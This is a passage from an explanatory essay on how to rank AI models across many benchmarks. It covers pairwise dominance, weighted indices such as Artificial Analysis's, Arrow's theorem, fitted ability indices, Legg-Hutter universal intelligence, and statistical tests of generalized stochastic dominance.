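Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four tests. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following months, and 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer sees this as a sign of growing specialisation after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. This may be right, but four models are too few to show it. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.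 Several tests were also close to their ceiling by then. Once most models score above 90% on a test, much of the difference between their scores is luck, which also lowers correlations.

### Five leading models from September 2026

Checking each pair of leading models shows directly how many are comparable. Five of the strongest in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis tested all five, and its announcements from July to September show that several pairs are incomparable.

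On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, the highest scores reported by Artificial Analysis (2026) were 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. On AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office workflows across several apps, the top models were GPT-6 Astra (69%), Grok 4.6 (67%), GLM-5.3 (62%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (60%), with no Claude model among them. In early September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 an overall index of 66, Opus 5 an index of 63, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 an index of 61. A model with a higher index than another must beat it on at least one of the tests in the index, so Fable 5.1 must beat GPT-5.6 Sol on at least one test, even though it scored lower on GDP.pdf.

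| Pair | First model leads on | Second model leads on | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 | GDP.pdf | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 | GDP.pdf, AutomationBench | Nothing in these results | Possibly |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | GDP.pdf, AutomationBench | Nothing in these results | Possibly |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 | GDP.pdf, AutomationBench | Nothing in these results | Possibly |
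| Fable 5.1, Opus 5 | GDP.pdf, overall index | Nothing in these results | Possibly |
| Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | Overall index | GDP.pdf | No |
| Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 | Overall index | AutomationBench | No |
| Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Overall index | CritPt (physics) | No |
| Opus 5, Grok 4.6 | Overall index | AutomationBench | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | GDP.pdf | AutomationBench | No |

The AA-Briefcase result comes from Artificial Analysis' September index update, and the CritPt result from its July report on Opus 5. At most four of the ten pairs are comparable. The number could be lower if a full set of scores included a test on which Opus 5 beats GPT-6 Astra, but more scores could not make any of the other six pairs comparable.

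Tests of similar work can also disagree. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, also has a test of tax work. Its *DAYJOB* reports that Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, the reverse of their order on GDP.pdf. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is cheaper than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, came first with 10.8%.

Sometimes one model leads in every category. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis's industry indices in mid-2026, while the order of several models below the top tier changed from one industry to another. However, each index averages several tests, which can hide a loss to another model on one of them. The current versions of all six, listed in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, also share two tests, so some agreement between them is automatic.

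### Luck and test conditions

Some of the leads in the table are small enough to be due to chance. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, GDP.pdf has 100 tasks, and each model attempts every task five times. Even if all 500 attempts were independent, a score near 27% would have a standard error of about two points, and the error is larger if a model tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 could therefore be chance, although Sol also finished ahead on AutomationBench. The hard physics set has only 40 problems, so a score of 50% would have a standard error between 3.5 and 8 points, depending on how much a model's five attempts at each problem vary.

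Other leads depend on the scoring rule. AutomationBench gives a model partial credit for each objective it completes, but no credit if it breaks one of the task's rules. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model completes every objective without breaking a rule. GPT-6 Astra is still first on that measure, at 41.6%, but the next models Artificial Analysis names are Fable 5.1 (32.1%) and Opus 5 (28.3%), not Grok 4.6. If that measure were the official score, the evidence that Grok 4.6 is incomparable with the two Claude models would disappear.

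How refusals are scored can matter even more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science, placing second, when an older model answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56%. Almost any serious rival would beat that score, so the model could no longer dominate those rivals, however well it did on other tests.

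The software around a model can also affect which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model solves 70% of a set of puzzles with the standard software and 90% with software adapted to it, while a rival solves 80% with the standard software. The rival leads if both models use the standard software. If each developer may supply its own software, the first model leads unless the rival gains at least 10 points by switching.

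## Can the scores be combined into one number, and what does the combining decide?

The simplest way to combine several scores is a weighted average, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to one. Among the five invented systems, A scores 90 in coding, 60 in biology and 70 in cyber, while B scores 80, 75 and 85. With equal weights, A averages 73.3 and B averages 80. With 0.7 on coding and 0.15 on each of the other two, A averages 82.5 and B still averages 80. A ranks above B whenever the weight on coding is more than 0.6, because A is 10 points ahead in coding and 15 behind in each of the others. The scores alone can't determine whether that weight should be above or below 0.6.

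If all the weights are positive, the average respects dominance, but it can produce only five of the eight rankings that do. A ranks above B only if coding has more than 60% of the weight, and D, the biology specialist, then always comes fourth. Someone who thinks A should be first, B second and D third therefore cannot get that ranking by weighting these scores.

A weighted average also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. Low scores in coding and cyber pull D's equal-weight average down to 48, but weak coding skills do not make a model's knowledge of viruses any safer.

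### Scales work like weights

Suppose the coding test ran from 0 to 500 instead of 0 to 100. A would score 450 and B 400, and with equal weights A would come out ahead, 193 to 187. Multiplying a test's scores by five has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight by five, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody has chosen the scales.

Artificial Analysis has to make this choice for its index, which mixes percentages with an Elo rating, a score calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the conversion for AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would raise that to 1.5 points, the same effect as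 doubling the test's weight.

Stretching a scale unevenly can change the ranking in ways that changing the weights cannot. If coding and biology each get half the weight and cyber gets none, plain percentages put B first and A second, with C and D tied. The logit transformation that Kearns used, which stretches both ends of the scale, changes the order to A, B, D, C, E, which no set of weights could produce from the plain percentages. A's step from 80 to 90 in coding now counts for more, as does D's very high score in biology. Dominance is the same on both scales, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

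### Tests as voters

One way to avoid choosing scales is to use only how each test ranks the models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tests are the voters and the AI models are the candidates. Under the pairwise majority voting rule, one model ranks above another if it does better on more of the tests.

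But majorities can contradict each other. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a formal logic exam, with three performance measures as the voters: accuracy, where higher is better, and time and length, where lower is better.

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
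| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

On one exam in a well-known benchmark, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so no ranking agrees with all three comparisons. A search found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 exams.

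Cycles are less common when nobody is searching for them. Across 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. There were almost no cycles when all three measures were versions of accuracy, but about 19% of cases had one when the measures were accuracy, time and length. Majority voting therefore works best when the measures nearly agree, which is also when there is least doubt about a single ranking.

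Another rule, the mean win rate, always produces a ranking. It is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a system wins, across all tests and rivals. Among the five invented systems, D wins 6 of its 12 comparisons and C wins 5, so D ranks higher. But if we remove A and B, C wins 5 of 6 and D wins 4, so C ranks higher, even though neither system's scores have changed. D had ranked higher because it beat A and B in biology, where C lost to both.

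The same thing happens with real models. When Gordienko and colleagues averaged 15 models' ranks for accuracy, time and length on a history exam, Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added Llama 2, which was the least accurate model but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind two models it had outranked. Adding one model caused this kind of reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects.

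### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this kind has some such fault. Applied to tests, the theorem concerns rules that take the rankings of three or more models by two or more tests and turn them into one overall ranking. No rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- It gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
- The answer compares every pair of models, allowing ties, and contains no cycles.
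- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".
- No single test always prevails over all the others.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, and the mean win rate breaks the fourth.

A standard proof shows how the first four conditions give one test complete control of the overall ranking. A group of tests is decisive if, whenever all its tests rank one model above another, the overall ranking does too. The third condition makes the group of all tests decisive. The proof then splits any decisive group into two parts and considers a case where the first part ranks three models in the order X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and any tests outside the group rank them Z, X, Y.

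The whole decisive group ranks Y above Z, so Y is above Z overall. If X is also above Z overall, that result matches only the first part's ranking, because every other test ranks Z above X. If X is not above Z, then Y must be above X, which matches only the second part's ranking, because every other test ranks X above Y. Under the fourth condition, this result holds however the tests rank any third model, and a further step extends it from one pair of models to all pairs. One of the two parts is therefore decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive test.

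Each alternative fails some condition. Dominance meets every condition except that all pairs be compared. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) uses it to compare training algorithms without forcing them into one ranking. Win rates compare all pairs, but they make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. If a law based its threshold on win rates, releasing a weak model could push a strong one over it.

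We can also drop the first condition and guarantee an answer only for rankings with some structure. Suppose we can line up the models so that each measure has one best model, and scores on that measure get worse as we move away from that model in either direction. For example, if the line runs from small models to large ones, the smallest might be the fastest and the largest the most accurate. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of voters then produces a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found that 41% of their combinations of models and measures had this structure in all 57 subjects. The share was 99% when every measure was a version of accuracy and 33% when the measures included time or length.

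Finally, a rule can use the size of the scores as well as their order. Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores, as Zhang and Hardt point out, but averages bring back the problem of choosing scales.

### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers have discussed these ways out for the problem of choosing between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no single formula for weighing these is the right one. Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn versus Arrow*, treated the five criteria as voters. Kuhn thought that many formulas were acceptable, but Arrow's theorem then suggests that none are. Okasha's way out is to use more information than rankings contain, such as whether one theory's advantage in accuracy is larger than its disadvantage in simplicity.

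Michael Morreau (2015) replied in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn Vindicated* that the first condition is too strong. A theory's simplicity does not change from one occasion to the next, so a rule for choosing between given theories never has to deal with every possible ranking by simplicity. This reply works fairly well for a list of finished AI models, whose scores are more or less settled. It works less well for a law that has to classify models that do not exist yet, because a developer can train a model with an unusual combination of strengths.

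In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel (2024) consider dimensions whose numbers carry different amounts of information. A score of 0% means a model solved nothing, but an Elo rating has no natural zero, since adding 100 to every rating would not change who beats whom. On some properties, models can only be ranked. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that several plausible conditions for combining such dimensions cannot all be met. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem depends on too strict a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view leaves many ways to combine the dimensions.

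The Artificial Analysis index mixes scales without contradiction. If the company added 100 to every Elo rating, it could subtract 600 instead of 500 and get the same index. This shows that the index can be coherent, but somebody still has to decide that 20 Elo points are worth one percentage point.

### Diverse tests make rankings unstable

How much the choice of weights matters depends on how much the tests disagree. Zhang and Hardt measured this in seven benchmarks that average scores across tests. Their measure of diversity runs from 0, when all tests rank the models identically, to about 1, when the rankings are random. To measure sensitivity, they calculated how the overall ranking would change if random answers replaced some of a test's correct ones. This replacement shrinks the gaps between models on that test by the same proportion, so it has the same effect as lowering the test's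 weight. They then searched for the combination of replacements that changed the overall ranking most.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when it was measured as the furthest any model moved in the ranking. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests with a diversity of 0.13, 12% of pairs changed order, while on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers science, mathematics and common sense and had a diversity of 0.82, 54% did.

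These are worst cases in which one test can count a hundred times as much as another. But even when no test could count more than twice as much as another, 13% of pairs on the leaderboard changed order, and one of the 100 models moved about 45 places. Part of the reason may be that the 100 models were the best of several thousand and therefore closely matched.

Zhang and Hardt also added weaker models to eleven benchmarks that use win rates, to see how much the order of the top fifth would change. The correlations with diversity were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps because the researchers had to estimate many missing scores. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading model moved by at least half the length of the list.

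Tests that cover many different dangers are likely to be diverse, so a legislator who uses them will get a ranking that depends heavily on the weights. Choosing similar tests instead makes the ranking stable, but they may miss a model that is dangerous in only one area.

The combining rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) assumed that a developer can reach the top of any test by training on its questions, and asked how many tests it would have to train on to rank first overall. On a benchmark of 24 tests and 4,507 models, the median model would need to be trained on 22 tests under the mean win rate, 13 under a plain average and 12 under pairwise majority. The average is probably easier to rig than the win rate because one perfect score on a hard test can raise an average a lot, while a win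 rate counts only the rivals overtaken. The mean win rate is therefore hard to rig, although irrelevant models can affect it. The study does not measure how easily a developer could lower its scores to stay below a legal threshold.

### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand. When it launched the current version in October 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, six models each led at least one of the index's nine tests.

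| Test | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
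| CritPt v2 (hard physics) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, and not making them up) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond (exam questions) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, but it would have come first if Terminal-Bench 4.0 had carried nearly all the weight. Each of the other systems that led a test would also have come first if that test had carried nearly all the weight, so any of six systems could have come first, depending on the weights.

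The weights also determine how much each task counts. With 40 physics problems and 657 office workflows, solving one more physics problem adds a quarter of a point to the index, about as much as completing 33 more workflows.

An index like this has the advantage that anyone can read its weights and object to them. Artificial Analysis has itself changed them several times. In January 2026 it gave 25% of the weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools, and in June it raised this to 34%. In October it renamed the category "Knowledge Work", moved GDP.pdf into it and set its weight at 25%.

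These revisions make it hard to compare scores over time. In the previous version, the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In the October version the gap was 12 points, although Artificial Analysis notes that the developer of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet released it for download. The company had changed both the tests and how much each test counted, so the wider gap does not show that open models had fallen further behind. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

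A total can also hide large differences between categories. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general ability, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total.

Weights can instead come from data about how people use AI. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, each of which weights abilities by how often they come up in that field's real tasks. This makes sense for buyers but would be a poor basis for a safety law. Very few jobs involve designing a virus, so an index based on frequency would give that ability almost no weight. Lawmakers who used a weighted score would need to justify the weights in some other way.

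### An index fitted to the scores

Nobody chose weights for the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Exam boards use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different papers.

The method assumes that each model m has one ability, C<sub>m</sub>, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D<sub>b</sub>, and a slope, α<sub>b</sub>. The predicted score is

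score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model should score close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. They initially set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. A computer then adjusted these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

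This leaves the scale undetermined, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would not change any prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, an old common-sense test named WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.

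The main benefit of the method is that it can compare models that have never been run on the same benchmark. Suppose one model scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1, and another scores 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 4, both with slope 1. Their estimated abilities are 2 and 3, so the second model ranks higher despite its lower score. The method estimates how much harder the second benchmark is from the scores of other models that were run on both. This matters because the collection has only about a fifth of all possible scores. A hand-weighted index needs a result, or at least an estimate, for every benchmark. When Raschka collected the new Artificial Analysis totals in early November 2026, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total.

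The drawback is that the method assumes ability is a single number. If every slope is positive, the formula predicts that a model with more ability than another will score higher on every benchmark, and therefore that no two models are incomparable. When two real models each score higher than the other on some benchmarks, the method treats this as error.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and they give examples where predictions based on it miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The predictions are good overall, explaining on average 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But the errors are systematic, and those for Claude match the second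 component that Epoch AI found.

The fitted index also has weights, although nobody sets them directly. A benchmark affects a model's estimated ability most when the model scores near 50%. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which the model scores 50% affects the estimate about five times as much as one on which it scores 95%. The weights also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same. A collection with many coding benchmarks will therefore favour models good at coding.

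If two models were tested on the same benchmarks and the slopes are positive, the fitted index still preserves dominance, because raising any of a model's scores can only raise its estimated ability. This is not guaranteed when the models were tested on different benchmarks. One model can score higher on every benchmark they share and still rank lower because of a bad result on a benchmark the other wasn't tested on.

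A fitted index is more useful for tracking progress over several years than for ranking the leading models. In late 2025 the ability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress. With gaps this small, adding a few benchmarks in one area could easily change the order.

### Weights from a principle

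Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of tests. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined the intelligence of an agent by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

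The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so the weight halves with each additional bit and simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

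Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The definition also needs a reference machine, meaning a fixed language in which to write the programs, because the length of a program depends on the language. Everything else in the formula follows from the idea of simplicity, which is why it looks as if it removes the need to choose weights.

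The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, though it makes little difference for many other purposes. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the shortest programs for the same task on two machines differ in length by at most a constant number of bits. A difference of 100 bits is trivial when programs are millions of bits long. But the formula gives most of the weight to the shortest programs, and a 100-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

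The choice of machine can change which agent ranks higher. In an example with two environments, agent P earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Q earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the shortest program is 3 bits long for the first environment and 6 bits long for the second, P scores 0.116 and Q scores 0.050. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, P scores 0.039 and Q scores 0.105.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the full measure does not prevent this. For any agent whose behaviour a computer can calculate, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores as close to the maximum as we like. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. Requiring a simple reference machine does not solve the problem, because deciding which machine is simple requires another reference machine.

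Leike and Hutter also proved that when the tests include all computable environments, any two agents that ever behave differently are incomparable under dominance. One environment leads up to the first moment at which the two agents would act differently, then rewards only the first agent's choice. Another leads up to the same moment but rewards only the second agent's choice. Each agent therefore does better than the other in at least one environment, so neither dominates.

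Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via Ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents without scoring them. Each environment again counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. An agent wins if the environments that count for it form a "large" set, according to a list of large sets chosen in advance. The list must follow three rules: adding environments to a large set leaves it large; the environments shared by two large sets also form a large set; and for every set, either it or the set of all other environments is large, but not both. Mathematicians call such a list an ultrafilter.

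The second rule prevents cycles. If P beats Q in a large set of environments and Q beats R in another, then P beats R in all the environments the two sets share, which also form a large set. The third rule gives every pair a result, even if it is a tie.

Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because there are infinitely many environments. The theorem's proof splits a decisive group repeatedly until one test remains, but an infinite group can go on splitting forever. However, nobody can write down an ultrafilter of this kind in full, because proving that one exists requires a form of the axiom of choice. Different ultrafilters also give different rankings, so choosing an ultrafilter replaces choosing weights. With a finite set of benchmarks, the only lists that follow all three rules are those in which one benchmark decides every comparison.

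## How can systems be compared without choosing weights?

Plain dominance needs no weights, but it treats a lead of one point the same as a lead of forty, and one bad result can make two systems incomparable. Other methods use more of the information in the scores and still leave a pair undecided when the answer depends on someone's priorities.

### Requiring every scoring function to agree

Suppose four systems each attempt three tasks, and each attempt gets a test score out of 100 and a human rating of poor, fair or good.

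| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80, fair | 80, fair | 80, fair | 80 |
| X | 90, good | 60, fair | 60, fair | 70 |
| Y | 70, good | 70, fair | 50, poor | 63 |
| Z | 50, poor | 70, fair | 60, good | 60 |

If we compare the systems task by task, none dominates another. For example, X beats Y on the first task but scores lower on the second. But if the three tasks are only a sample of the work the systems might do, it shouldn't matter which task produced which result.

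Generalized stochastic dominance compares systems using many scoring functions instead of one. A scoring function gives a value to every pair of grades a system could get on a task, such as "70 and fair", and the system's overall value is its average over the tasks. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) places one system above another only if the first system's average is at least as high under every scoring function that fits what we know about the grades.

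If we know only that higher grades are better, Y ranks above Z. Z's results can be reordered as 60 and good, 70 and fair, and 50 and poor, and Y matches or beats each of them. X and Y are still incomparable because X has the best single result, but a scoring function that depends almost entirely on reaching 70 would rank Y higher, since Y reaches it twice.

Now suppose differences between test scores are also meaningful, so that a rise of 10 points is worth the same wherever it starts. This rules out the function that gives extra credit for reaching 70, because it makes the step from 60 to 70 worth far more than the step from 80 to 90. The ratings still have only an order, so we know that good is better than fair but not by how much. Every remaining scoring function multiplies the test score by some positive number and adds a fixed value for each rating. X now ranks above Y, because it has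 a higher average test score and its ratings (good, fair, fair) are at least as good as Y's (good, fair, poor). X ranks above Z for the same reasons.

Of the six pairs, none is comparable task by task, one is comparable using order alone, and three are comparable using score differences. W is still incomparable with the other three systems. It has the highest average test score but is the only system without a "good" rating.

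The method avoids weights, but it still makes assumptions about scores. It treats equal differences in score as equal improvements, and somebody who thinks that 80 to 90 is a bigger step than 40 to 50 will reject that assumption. It also requires a score of 70 to mean the same thing on every task. Jansen and colleagues accept this second requirement because it ensures that adding or removing other systems never changes the order of two systems, whereas it can with win rates.

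A computer can compare two systems under infinitely many scoring functions without checking each one. It uses linear programming, a standard way to find the smallest or largest value of a quantity under a list of constraints, to find the scoring function least favourable to the first system. If the first system is level or ahead under that function, it is level or ahead under all of them.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on eight classifiers, programs that sort cases into groups such as spam and ordinary email. They ran each classifier on 16 data sets and measured its accuracy, how well it ranked likely cases above unlikely ones, and the error in its estimated probabilities. When they used only the order of the scores, they could compare 2 of the 28 pairs of classifiers. When they also used the differences between scores, a method called gradient boosting ranked above the other seven, and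 two classifiers that could not be compared with each other shared second place.

Requiring every improvement to be worth at least some minimum amount could strengthen the ordering further, but even the highest minimum that the data allowed left two pairs undecided. A tiny minimum also made the statistical test more sensitive. With it, the test confirmed that gradient boosting was better than five of its rivals, but not that it was better than the other two, so its first place may partly reflect the choice of the 16 data sets.

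### Testing whether a system is undominated

The systems that no other system dominates form the undominated set. In the example above, this set is W and X if we use score differences. It also includes Y if we use only order, and it includes all four systems if we compare task by task.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, proved that using the extra information never enlarges the undominated set. They compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Because running times depend heavily on the computer, they used only the order of the times, but for accuracy they also used the size of the differences. Plain dominance ruled out none of the classifiers. Generalized stochastic dominance ruled out four, because a simple decision tree dominated each of them.

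These results describe 80 particular data sets, and a different sample might have given a different set. Jansen and colleagues therefore designed a test of whether a system would be undominated across the whole population of data sets. The test starts from the assumption that some rival dominates the system, and it looks for evidence against this, one rival at a time:

1. Find the scoring function under which the rival does worst compared with the system, and record how far behind the rival is.
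2. Shuffle the two sets of results at random, so that any real difference between the system and the rival disappears, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
3. If the rival's real shortfall is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, reject the idea that this rival dominates the system.

The system passes if the test rejects this hypothesis for every rival. The test of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, used a stricter cut-off to account for six comparisons. It rejected the hypothesis for four rivals but not for the decision tree or logistic regression, so the support vector machine did not pass overall. The four rejections would have held even if 7 of the 80 data sets had come from an unrelated source.

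Failing the test doesn't show that a system is dominated. In a second study, with 62 data sets, a newly proposed classifier failed the test against each of five established ones. It may be worse than one of them, or 62 data sets may be too few to tell. If a law relied on the test, a small sample would work against developers if they had to prove that their systems were dominated to escape regulation, and in their favour if regulators had to prove that a system was undominated.

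### Language models

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to writing. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding method is a rule for picking one. For each of 50 openings from Wikipedia and news articles, the study compared the human continuation with five by one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, each produced with a different decoding method. Each of the 300 texts had an automatic quality score and ratings from two people on a five-point scale. The test used the size of differences in the automatic score but only the order of the human ratings.

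The human texts passed the test against all five methods, so they belong in the undominated set. No method was at least as good as they were under every scoring function, though this doesn't show that they were best. The evidence is fragile, since the result would no longer be significant if two of the 50 openings came from an unrelated source. Both raters were study authors, although they did not know which texts were human. The automatic score already combines coherence, variety and predictability by a fixed formula, so part of the weighting was done before the comparison.

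In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to compare 13 current language models. They asked each model to write programs in seven programming languages, then measured the correct programs' running time, energy use and memory use. They did not combine these measures into one score because priorities differ between, for example, a phone app that needs to save energy and a cloud service that needs to be fast. Under their definition, one model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none.

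| Competition | Problems | Undominated models | Models that GPT-6 Astra dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCodeComp | 99 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 12 |
| CLBGComp | 10 | GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 12 |

The lists are short partly because the measures overlap. Programs that run longer generally use more energy, and the correlation between the models' results on these two measures was 0.91 in one competition and 0.97 in the other. The models' results on memory hardly differed.

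The lists are also short because small differences count as ties. Rua and colleagues argue that a dominated model is worse under any weighting, but this is guaranteed only if the differences they treat as ties are really zero. In LeetCodeComp, Claude Fable 5.1 won 51% of its memory comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 50%. A buyer who cared only about memory could not rule out Fable 5.1 on these figures, although GPT-6 Astra officially dominates it.

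A model can also stay on the list because there is too little data to show that another model dominates it. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote correct programs for only 22 of the 70 combinations of problem and language in CLBGComp, too few to show a significant difference from GPT-6 Astra on the measures compared. GPT-6 Astra solved all 70, so it would almost certainly have dominated GLM-5.3 Flash if correctness had been a fourth measure.

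### Finding typical and unusual rankings

Averaging over tasks hides how much the order of the systems changes from one task to another. Rodemann and Blocher keep a separate partial order for each task and use a depth function to measure how typical each order is. Depth extends the idea of a median. It is high for values near the middle of the data and low for outliers.

A partial order lies between several others if it includes every comparison they all make and no comparison that none of them makes. Suppose one task shows only that system P beats system Q, and another shows only that P beats R. The order in which P beats both Q and R lies between these two, because each of its comparisons comes from one of the tasks. An order in which Q beats R does not, because neither task shows that. An order's depth is roughly the share of groups of observed orders whose members it lies between, counting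 only groups with no redundant members.

Rodemann and Blocher compared three training algorithms on eight training problems, using the error each algorithm reached in a fixed time and the time it needed to reach a fixed error. The most typical order had a depth of 0.65. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older type of network on the text of *War and Peace*. On that problem, the simplest algorithm beat the other two, which were designed as improvements on it. Rodemann and Blocher suggest that the network's age may explain this, since the other seven problems used newer designs.

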